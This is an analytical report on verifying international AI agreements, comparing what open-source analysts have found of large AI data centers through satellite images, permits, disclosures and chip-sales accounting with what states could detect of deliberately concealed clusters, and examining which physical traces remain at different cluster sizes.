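# Do open-source findings understate or overstate what states could detect of undeclared AI clusters?

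## What is being compared when people ask what states could detect?

The most capable AI systems run on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, in buildings big enough to photograph from orbit. Researchers outside government have located many of the largest buildings using commercial satellite images, building permits, news reports and company announcements. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would limit dangerous AI development by controlling the chips. A state that signed one could cheat by hiding some of its chips, so the question is how likely other states would be to notice.

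People draw opposite conclusions from the civilian record about what states could detect. Some treat it as a minimum, because a government can read every permit, newspaper and commercial image that a civilian can, and also has its own satellites, intercepts, spies and customs files. It should therefore find whatever civilians find and more. Others treat the record as inflated, because the companies in it mostly weren't hiding. They filed permits, talked to journalists and left their cooling fans in plain view. A state breaking a treaty would avoid all of that where it could, so success at finding the companies is poor evidence of how often anyone would catch the state.

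In *How to Catch a GPU*, an analysis of where treaties on AI hardware would break down, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites reliably pick out facilities drawing more than about 10 megawatts (MW). They warn that their estimates "assume the facility is not deliberately hidden", but also allow that intelligence agencies may have capabilities that open research does not reflect.

### Clusters, and why large ones show

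An AI cluster is a set of AI chips at one site, networked so that they can work on one task, such as training a single model. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, defines a data center differently, counting nearby buildings as one if they share a hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network joins them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a developer who splits a training run needing 100,000 chips across 20 clusters of 5,000 chips, each at its own site. They think a state determined to cheat could easily afford the split if it raised the cost by 30%. A search only for giant clusters would miss all 20 sites.

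Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, a unit of AI computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates a site's total by adding up the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that its chips can perform and dividing by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>, the figure for one H100. The electricity needed per H100-equivalent keeps falling. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW, or 1 kilowatt each. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kilowatts each. If a treaty set a fixed limit in H100-equivalents, a cluster at that limit would therefore get physically smaller as chips improved.

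Large clusters are conspicuous mainly because the electricity they use becomes heat that has to leave the building. Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers by three signatures, or observable traces, that occur together: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Construction takes months or years, during which satellite images show the land clearing and then the roofs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists AI researchers, operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors among the people whose accounts could reveal a site. Chip purchases also leave records, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of these traces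 are harder to notice at smaller facilities. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a cooling plant that looks odd on such a small building. At 1,000, its chillers resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container.

### Unannounced, undeclared and concealed

An unannounced cluster is one that its owner has not publicized but has made no special effort to hide. An undeclared cluster is one that a state has not reported although an agreement requires it to. A concealed cluster is one whose builder takes steps to keep it from being found. A cluster can fit one of these definitions without fitting another. For example, a state could leave a cluster off its treaty list even though a company had already advertised it. A state could also report a military cluster to inspectors in confidence and hide it from everyone else.

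The case that worries treaty designers is a cluster that is both undeclared and concealed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers hiding clusters on the seabed, in mines with their own power supply, and inside ordinary industrial buildings, and rates the industrial building as the easiest of these.

A facility can be undeclared only if some state had to declare it. Under the nuclear agreements that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes, states must report the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. International inspectors check those reports, and national intelligence agencies may tip them off about facilities the reports omit. The same text explains "undeclared" as "secret", which is natural enough for a hidden enrichment plant but leaves out the duty to declare.

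As of early December 2026, no known agreement obliged states to declare their AI clusters, though governments had reached agreements on related matters. In September the United States and China set up what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Super intelligence, or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments' statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents. A mechanism for such reports was still not running in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord in that headline covers supply chain security, including the theft and smuggling of AI technology.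 Trump and Xi later agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Inside the United States, the September accord between Trump and the heads of the big AI companies is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A bill before Congress would require operators of AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the administration is also preparing export rules under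 which some data centers abroad would need licenses once they passed the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s. The bill and the export rules would bind companies, but neither would require one state to declare anything to another. Washington would still gain useful information about foreign sites from the license files, which civilians probably couldn't read.

No treaty has yet required anyone to declare AI clusters, so no cluster is known to be undeclared in the legal sense. Analysts have so far found announced and unannounced sites. Some builders may already be concealing clusters for reasons unrelated to a treaty, such as having bought smuggled chips.

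### What counts as detecting a cluster

"Detect" can mean finding a site, recognizing it as an AI site, estimating its size, or knowing who uses it and for what, and each requires different evidence.

Epoch AI identified Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, after a New York Times report gave a rough location. Its researchers searched satellite images of the county, saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in on buildings that might have been data centers. Finding these buildings was a separate step from recognizing them, which the researchers did by comparing them with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

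Analysts can miss an undeclared AI cluster or mistake an ordinary site for one. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips, so an analyst looking for fans could miss it. A search of electricity records for large loads that stay flat day and night would also turn up many cryptocurrency mines, which have the same profile. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The risk of such errors is one reason treaty designers tend to treat a remote sighting as a lead. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite images and open-source information identify suspect sites for inspectors to visit.

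Analysts infer a data center's size in steps. They estimate its cooling capacity from its cooling equipment, then the power its computing equipment can draw, and then the number of chips, guessing the chip type from what the owner has been buying. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. An error in an early step carries through to the later ones. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an impossible figure for a building of that size, before it caught the mistake. It now estimates that its figures for the power drawn by computing equipment are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

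Use is the hardest thing to establish from outside. For the Omaha site as a whole, Epoch AI gives the owner, the status, the likely chip types and an estimate of 199,000 H100-equivalents, but it marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Rental deals between AI companies and data center owners are often secret. Stanford HAI's interview on intelligence work, *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a satellite can count the trucks on a bridge, but it takes people to work out why they are there.

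A treaty's terms determine how much of this is needed to enforce it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. To enforce a cap on the size of sites, a state has to find, recognize and measure them. To enforce a ban on certain kinds of training, it also has to learn what goes on inside, possibly at a site that has been known for years. These steps can also happen out of order. An informant might describe a secret training project before anyone knows where it is.

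People also confuse two measures of success, coverage and detection probability. Coverage is the share of the world's AI computing capacity at sites that an open-source database has located. Epoch AI estimated its own coverage at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Detection probability is the chance that a searcher finds a given cluster within a given time. Epoch's database concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, so 46% coverage doesn't mean that any particular cluster has a 46% chance of being found. A huge new site in Texas would have a much higher chance than that, and a small site in a country that publishes no permits would have a lower one.

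### Who is searching

Open-source analysts are people outside government who work from public or purchasable information, including commercial satellite images. The usual term for the government side is national technical means, which in treaties refers to a state's own technical systems, especially satellites, for monitoring another state's compliance. *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to the Cold War, when arms control treaties prohibited interference with these systems but deliberately left them undefined so that the parties kept some flexibility over their methods. The article also cites a newer phrase, "public technical means", for the civilian counterpart.

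Writers on AI treaties use the older term more loosely. Wasil and colleagues apply it to any method that a state can use without the suspect's approval, including whistleblowers, customs data and financial records as well as satellites and energy monitoring. It is clearer to keep the treaty term for technical systems and to use "state intelligence" for everything a government can collect on another state, including satellites, intercepts, human sources and procurement records. An engineer who talks to a foreign embassy and a leaked invoice for chillers are not technical systems, but either might reveal more about a concealed cluster than a year of satellite passes, particularly about who uses it and for what.

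Ulrich and colleagues write that governments have "a far greater capacity" than private groups to discover weapons programs. They attribute this largely to intelligence sources and methods, but also to negotiated inspections and information-sharing. The part of the advantage that depends on such agreements wouldn't exist for AI clusters today.

### The grid

The comparison has two variables, the searcher and the builder, which gives four cases.

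| | Builder not hiding | Builder hiding |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-source analysts searching** | Nearly all the public evidence on AI clusters | Very little on AI; some cases from other fields, such as a North Korean missile factory that civilian analysts identified |
| **A state searching** | Presumably strong results, mostly classified | The treaty question |

Nearly all the public evidence is about open-source analysts looking for clusters that nobody is hiding, while the treaty question is about states looking for hidden ones. Going from one to the other changes both the searcher and the builder's behavior, and the arguments for "understate" and "overstate" each cover only one of these changes. For a given cluster size and search period, if states have every public source and more, they are at least as likely as analysts to detect the same builder's cluster. If hiding works at all, states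 are less likely to detect a cluster when its builder hides it. Both can be true, and whether a state does better against a hiding builder than analysts do against an open one still depends on how much the state's extra sources add and how much hiding takes away.

Both statements have exceptions. A state has to be looking, and an agency with other priorities may neglect permits and trade news that a hobbyist reads regularly. Attempts to hide a cluster can also make it easier to detect. Putting a very large cluster on the seabed takes a marine logistics operation, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* rates satellite imagery as probably powerful at spotting that build-out, though much weaker once the cluster is in place.

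## What have open-source analysts found, and how much of it rested on disclosure?

By late 2026 Epoch AI had located 99 AI data centers whose computing equipment could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW). The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its owner is SpaceXAI, formed when SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

Most of the finds whose history Epoch AI has described began with information that an owner, a newspaper or a data provider had published. Researchers then used satellite images and permits to locate the buildings, follow the construction and estimate the size. They have occasionally spotted a site in the images that they weren't looking for, and in one case the images cast doubt on an owner's account of its own progress. So there is some evidence of detection without the owner's help, but much less than the size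 of the database suggests.

### From a lead to an estimate

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news stories, third-party databases, social media posts and its own older list of computing clusters. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was on the older list. Aterio, an outside data provider, had reported the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center. The lead for Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, was the New York Times report described earlier.

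The newspaper article narrowed the search from more than 3,000 US counties to one, which made it practical to look through free satellite images by eye for freshly cleared land. Without the article, the researchers would have had to check large construction sites across the country or wait for another lead. When images are not enough to pinpoint a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for text, which often turns up a permit with a more precise address.

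The best example of a find without a direct lead is in New Albany, Ohio. While searching a business park there for one of the sites of Meta's Prometheus data center, the researchers noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centers they had not known about. This is decent evidence that someone searching the right few square kilometers will spot sites that nobody has pointed out. It is weaker evidence that they would find an isolated site, since the researchers searched that park only because Meta had a site there.

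Once Epoch AI has a location, it examines documents as well as images. Data centers in the United States normally need air quality permits for their backup diesel generators, and these permits at least give the number and capacity of the generators. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. Companies also volunteer a good deal of information. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and chip count for Abilene, the builder Mortensen described its work on Meta's Hyperion site, and Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus data centers.

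The researchers had six separate indications of power capacity at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from their models of cooling equipment and chips. These ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW) per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW. Where they had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were 77% to 118% of it. That is impressive for a method based on counting fans, but they had tuned the model partly on the same reference figures. The model also relies on published specifications for hundreds of cooling products. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from earlier disclosure, but it would remain as accurate if every owner stopped disclosing.

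The last step, from power to chips, depends more on current disclosure, because Epoch AI usually has to work from the owner's known purchases. It assumes that chips go into service about three months after sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for instance, it assumes a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. Without known purchases, the researchers would still have a power figure, but the range of possible computing capacity would be much wider.

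### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

In an earlier attempt, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, gathered data on about 500 systems, mainly from company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and records of notable AI models. They estimated that their dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025, and it included about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. It had little data on Google, which used its own chips internally and rarely publicized where they were. Ordinary corporate reticence was enough to leave this large gap.

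Epoch AI's newer database began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) put them at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. By September 16, 2026, the database had 86 sites and 44% coverage, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by December 3 its coverage had reached the 46% given earlier.

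Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the capacity at its listed sites with an estimate of all the AI chips in the world. The world total comes mostly from the chip sellers' accounts. If a seller reports $30 billion in revenue from a chip that costs $30,000 on average, it has sold about a million of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Errors in the site estimates, the price estimates or the revenue figures help explain the wide interval around the 46%. There is also a timing mismatch, because the world total includes some chips that are in transit or waiting for installation. Sellers book a sale when they deliver the hardware to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler.

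Coverage differs from detection probability partly because it weights sites by capacity, so Colossus 2 adds as much to coverage as 18 sites the size of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, discussed below. Epoch AI also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so a chip installed in an older building in 2022 counts toward the world total but will probably never count toward the share that Epoch AI has located. Calculating a detection probability would require knowing how many sites the researchers tried to find and missed, which nobody knows.

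The searching has also improved less than the rise in coverage suggests. Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana were all in the database in November 2025, when its 13 sites held 2.5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, those four alone hold about 4.1 million, so some of the increase came from chips arriving in buildings the researchers had already located.

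The missing share is also easy to misread. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly quoted the 15% figure as a share of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. But the sites the article describes are Prometheus and Colossus 2, and Epoch AI based its chip count for Colossus 2 partly on Musk's tweets. Much of the other 85% was at sites that Epoch AI hadn't yet got around to, not at hidden ones, as its expansion from 13 sites to 86 in ten months suggests.

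### Chips without a named owner

Chip sellers' accounts make it possible to count chips whose locations are unknown, which offers a check on what might be missing. As noted earlier, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner, leaving 4.5 million untraced.

Epoch AI infers who owns AI chips rather than tracing individual chips. It starts from Nvidia's statements that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from four or five very large customers, splits that half using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what the customers say they spent on equipment. Its estimates are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which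 implies a total near 20 million.

The remainder may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from both the "Other" category and the overall total, because some of Oracle's chips had been counted twice. If the 4.5 million predates the correction, the current figure is nearer 3.5 million.

Most of the chips in "Other" probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. Still, if Epoch AI has the big companies' shares about right, any secret cluster built from diverted American chips would draw mainly on this pool. The pool sets only a loose limit on the size of such a cluster, since 4.5 million H100-equivalents would fill Colossus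 2 three times over.

Research on smuggling gives a narrower range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median estimate is inferred. Public trade statistics provide some support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst can infer from this gap that a lot of hardware probably crossed the border, but not which buildings it went to.

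This kind of accounting also assigns chips to owners rather than countries, and an American cloud company may keep its chips abroad or rent them to a foreign customer. It is weakest for chips made inside the country that is hiding them. Epoch AI credits all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, without naming them. Nvidia has to report its revenue to investors, but a government that wanted to hide a cluster could have a domestic chipmaker understate its output or say nothing, and Nvidia's accounts would then put no limit on the cluster's size. This gap is growing in China. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance.

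### The Chinese sites

Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86, or about 3.5%. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned a larger share of the world's AI chips, just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would bring China's share to roughly 9%.

Coverage of China looks worse when measured by capacity than by number of sites. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Horinger and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei together hold an estimated 113,000, or about 6% of that. A third site as big as Horinger would raise the share to about 10%. These numbers are rough, and China's stock has grown since, but both shares are far below the 46% that Epoch AI estimates for the world. A higher size threshold can't explain the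 gap, because Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

Several other things could explain the low count of Chinese sites. Epoch AI began with American sites and has had less time to work on those elsewhere. It says that local governments differ in which permits they publish and that regulations vary especially from country to country. The evidence it names for the Chinese sites at Horinger and Zhangbei includes no permits. Chinese capacity may also be spread across more, smaller buildings. Globaia attributes the low count to the limits of what open sources can verify.

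Secrecy is not clearly the explanation. China accounted for 15% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, which relied mainly on announcements. Their measure differs from Epoch AI's, so the two shares aren't directly comparable, but a 15% share is not a sign that Chinese owners were unusually secretive. An appendix to the paper concludes that they may have become more secretive without reducing the dataset's coverage.

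Horinger is better documented than Zhangbei. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. It doesn't explain how the researchers found the site, but they probably didn't need to search Inner Mongolia for it, because an official ceremony preceded the start of land clearing in October 2023.

After that, the researchers relied mostly on images. They could see that the western and southern zones of the campus had enough cooling for AI but the northern zone did not. Colored smears on a building's cooling fans were part of their evidence that it was running. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so only moving blades leave a colored trace. In March 2026 they saw water vapor above the cooling towers of one building. Another building had new towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so they concluded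 that it wasn't yet operating at full capacity.

Even so, the estimate of 81,000 relies on information that someone chose to publish. Epoch AI used company disclosures as well as images, and multiplied the buildings' capacity by a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. If it had assumed full racks, its estimate would have been about 107,000. For a building that was structurally complete but not yet running, it used a local government notice of a "completion acceptance filing" and allowed three more months for server installation.

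Analysts relied less on the owner's disclosures for Alibaba's site. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) bases its timeline on satellite images, the cooling model and chip efficiency, and doesn't mention any company disclosure. In a December 2025 image, some chillers had snow in their fan openings. The researchers took these to be idle, because warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow. They worked from just two high-resolution images.

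The site's location was publicly known, however. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* records that Alibaba opened a large facility in Zhangbei County in 2016, and a national program launched in 2021 favors the county for its wind and solar power.

Estimates of computing capacity also depend heavily on identifying the chips. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, 170 MW and 169 MW, but Epoch AI credits Horinger with 81,000 H100-equivalents and Zhangbei with 32,000. It believes Huawei is using its own chips at Horinger, while Alibaba is using Nvidia's H20, a weaker model made for the Chinese market, at Zhangbei. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the same power would run about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who could measure the power exactly but did not know which chips were inside would be uncertain about the capacity by a factor of six.

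### Where images contradicted the public account

The strongest evidence that satellite images add information beyond what was disclosed comes from *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that also uses such images to study nuclear sites. The paper examines a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and the first Colossus site in Memphis.

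In October 2024 the Emirati builder Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and disturbed earth inside it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end, and the metal framing was nearing completion only around August. According to the analysis, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the press release was optimistic or strategically timed. Khazna had first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had set a date of December 2026 for the initial phase alone.

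An image of the same land from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst could not have identified the project as a data center from that image, which became informative only after Khazna said what it was building.

In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The photographs came from an airplane flight commissioned for the purpose, although the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could have shown the same thing. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, within the limit of 15 that xAI had by then.

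Epoch AI also noticed in images that construction on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin had paused in January 2025, which suggested that the phase would take longer than planned.

In all these cases, the analysts knew where the site was and what it was for before they checked the claim. The images gave independent evidence about progress and equipment, which is valuable for monitoring a declared site, but these cases don't show that an analyst would have found the site unaided. The Federation of American Scientists calls such images "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", partly because even very large data centers may look too generic to identify without already knowing where they are. The find in New Albany suggests that this is a little too pessimistic, at least for an analyst who is already looking at the right business park.

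### Removing the sources one at a time

The table below gives a judgment of what would have happened to each find if analysts had lost one source but kept the others.

| Find | No press | No permits | No company or official statements | No purchasable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Madison County | Probably missed, or found later | Survives | Survives | Cleared land visible, buildings hard to identify |
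| Amazon and Microsoft, New Albany | Survives if Meta's statements lead to the area | Survives | Survives if the press leads to the area | Probably missed |
| Stargate, Abilene | Survives | Survives | Survives, with a less certain size | Survives, sized from statements and permits |
| Huawei, Horinger | Survives | Survives | Perhaps missed; size much less certain | Location survives, but not which buildings are running |
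| Alibaba, Zhangbei | Survives | Survives | Size estimate survives if the location is known | Location survives, size mostly lost |
| Ajman steelwork discrepancy | Survives | Survives | No claim to contradict | Probably lost |
| Colossus turbines | Survives | Turbines counted, but no limit to compare them with | Survives | Survives, because the photographs came from an airplane |

Losing only press reports would weaken analysts' findings modestly. The clearest loss would be Madison County, though Amazon or a local official might have revealed that site eventually. Reporters often find a site at about the same time as its owner announces it, so either source can usually make up for the loss of the other.

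In the published examples, permits rarely provide the first lead. They are more useful for judging a site's size and future, because an application may describe buildings that don't exist yet. Epoch AI says its view of a site's future is less clear without regulatory documents, particularly before construction starts. Its Horinger entry is a rough example of working without permits. The researchers can date existing buildings, but have to infer later phases from reports, local notices and how long earlier buildings took.

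Tenders, public invitations to bid for construction or equipment, would make no difference to these seven finds. Epoch AI doesn't list tenders among its main sources. They could still matter in countries where public bodies have to advertise their purchases, but these finds aren't evidence either way.

Analysts would have lost the most without company and official statements. Ajman would have remained an unidentified construction yard for longer, and they might not have noticed Horinger at all. Their estimate of Horinger's capacity would also have been far less certain, because the chip type and occupancy rate both came at least partly from others' reports.

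If analysts could no longer buy satellite images, they would keep most of the locations and construction dates but lose most of their independent estimates of size. Epoch AI could still use free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which are frequent and show cleared land and new buildings. But each pixel covers 10 meters, and counting the fans on a cooling unit takes a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Analysts would also lose some images that are free to view, such as Google Earth's detailed pictures of Ajman, which came from the commercial operator Airbus. One of those pictures was the basis for doubting Khazna's claim about the steel.

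A government can cut off users who depend on it for satellite images, for reasons unrelated to the images. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's accounts on a government platform that distributes commercial imagery, and restored access within days. The suspension applied to one customer of a government service, not to ordinary sales, so it doesn't show that researchers would lose access in a dispute over AI.

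Removing one source at a time also makes the record look more robust than it would be against a state that was hiding something. Abilene survives every column because any of its six indications of power capacity can substitute for another, but several of them depend on the owners and local authorities being willing to publish. A government that wanted to hide a cluster could stop the announcements, keep the permits offline and discourage the press all at once. Analysts would then lose their leads to Madison County, Abilene, Ajman and probably Horinger. Only finds like New Albany would remain, along with sites like Zhangbei where an analyst already had some reason to look.

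Analysts could try to make up for the missing leads by searching everywhere, but buying the commercial satellite images would be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Inner Mongolia covers about 1.2 million square kilometers, so imaging it once would cost around $18 million at the lowest price, and more at the resolution needed to recognize cooling equipment. Analysts could save most of that by looking for new construction in free images and buying detailed images only of the candidates, but they would still have to tell the data centers from warehouses and factories.

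## How well can a large AI cluster be physically hidden?

Anyone searching a region the size of Inner Mongolia for an unknown cluster is looking for a building that uses a lot of electricity and gives off almost all of it as heat. A builder can change how the building looks and where the heat comes out, but not how much heat there is. That gives searchers something to look for, whether they use commercial images or a government's better ones. But the heat from a small cluster isn't distinctive, and there is limited published evidence on how small a cluster must be for this to be true.

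### What shows at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten analyze clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents in detail and discuss 100,000 more briefly. The table uses their rate of about 1 kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent and their figures for US commercial buildings. The cooling entry for 100,000 is an extrapolation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Likely cooling equipment | How common that is on US commercial buildings |
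|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Several very large cooling towers, or many smaller units | Rare in this quantity |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 3% of buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers serve 3% of buildings and 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six small units with outdoor condensers | 43% of buildings have packaged air conditioners of this kind |

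Estimates of a cluster's power draw are rough. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW on their own, and about 150 MW with the processors, network cards, power supplies and switches around them. Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI projects 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent at Google's Omaha site, and at that rate 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only 44 MW. A searcher who could recognize any cluster drawing more than 10 MW might therefore catch one with 7,000 original H100s but miss one with 20,000 H100-equivalents built from the newest chips.

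Cooling equipment distinguishes a data center from other buildings more than any other feature. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building of about 2,000 square meters, and the cluster stands out because its cooling plant is unusually large for a building that size. A cluster ten times larger would need perhaps 20,000 square meters. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings that size have a cooling tower, so a searcher would have to notice the amount of cooling, not just its presence. The number of towers may not be striking, since three or four as large as Google's in Omaha would be enough for 100 MW, but their fans would be hard to mistake for a hotel's.

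Some cooling equipment is also hard to see. According to the Federation of American Scientists, analysts can identify a data center's main features in images with 50-centimeter resolution, but generally not the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors. When a builder makes a cluster smaller and uses air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, searchers need sharper images to see the equipment, and what they see is weaker evidence of an AI cluster.

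Heat sensors offer another way to look at the same trace. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. SatVu, a company that sells thermal satellite images, has published one of a large US data center and says the heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards makes clear which parts of the site are active. However, SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim, and nobody was hiding the site. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal images of data centers as a subject for future research.

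The heat given off per square meter hardly changes with a cluster's size, but a smaller cluster gives a satellite less area to pick out. A 2,000-square-meter building that releases 10 MW gives off 5 kW per square meter, about five times the strongest sunlight, and a 12-meter container that releases 100 kW still gives off more than 3 kW per square meter. SatVu's newest satellite, launched in March 2026, has pixels as small as 3.5 meters across, so the building would fill about 160 of them and the container two or three. On the American Landsat-8 satellite, whose thermal images have a resolution of 100 meters, the building would fill a fifth of one pixel. Much of the heat also leaves as warm air or water vapor, which is harder to pick up from orbit than a hot surface.

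The largest clusters have obvious power supplies. The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations in images of the first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had given the planned capacity of one as 150 MW. Another was about the same size, so the analysts inferred that it could also supply 150 MW, which agreed with the utility's announcements. Substations are less useful as evidence in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where they may be inside buildings.

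To find a smaller cluster, a searcher would need the utility's records, which a foreign government can't normally read. A steady 10 MW load would appear in those records alongside smelters, paper mills and large hospital campuses. A 1 MW cluster would look like a cold-storage warehouse, and a 100 kW cluster would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A site that generated its own electricity wouldn't appear in the records, though its generators would add exhaust stacks, fuel deliveries and more heat.

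A large site reveals the most while it is being built. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a well-timed image of the foundations can show how the rows of racks will run. Once the building is finished, little visibly changes except the cars in the parking lot. The Federation limited its guidance on recognizing data centers to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warned that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings, which may leave no groundwork to see. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a building about the size of a supermarket, while one of 100 can be delivered already housed in a container.

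The number of deliveries a cluster needs is roughly proportional to its size. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s, so 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers and 100 chips fill 13. Network equipment adds more deliveries, and Teague and his co-authors cite a design for 8,192 chips that calls for 292 switches. Data centers also need many other specialized parts, which is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suppliers' public statements and private documents among the possible clues to hidden sites. A supplier would probably remember an unexplained order for 10 MW of cooling, but not an order for six rooftop units. Smaller sites also have fewer employees who could talk about them.

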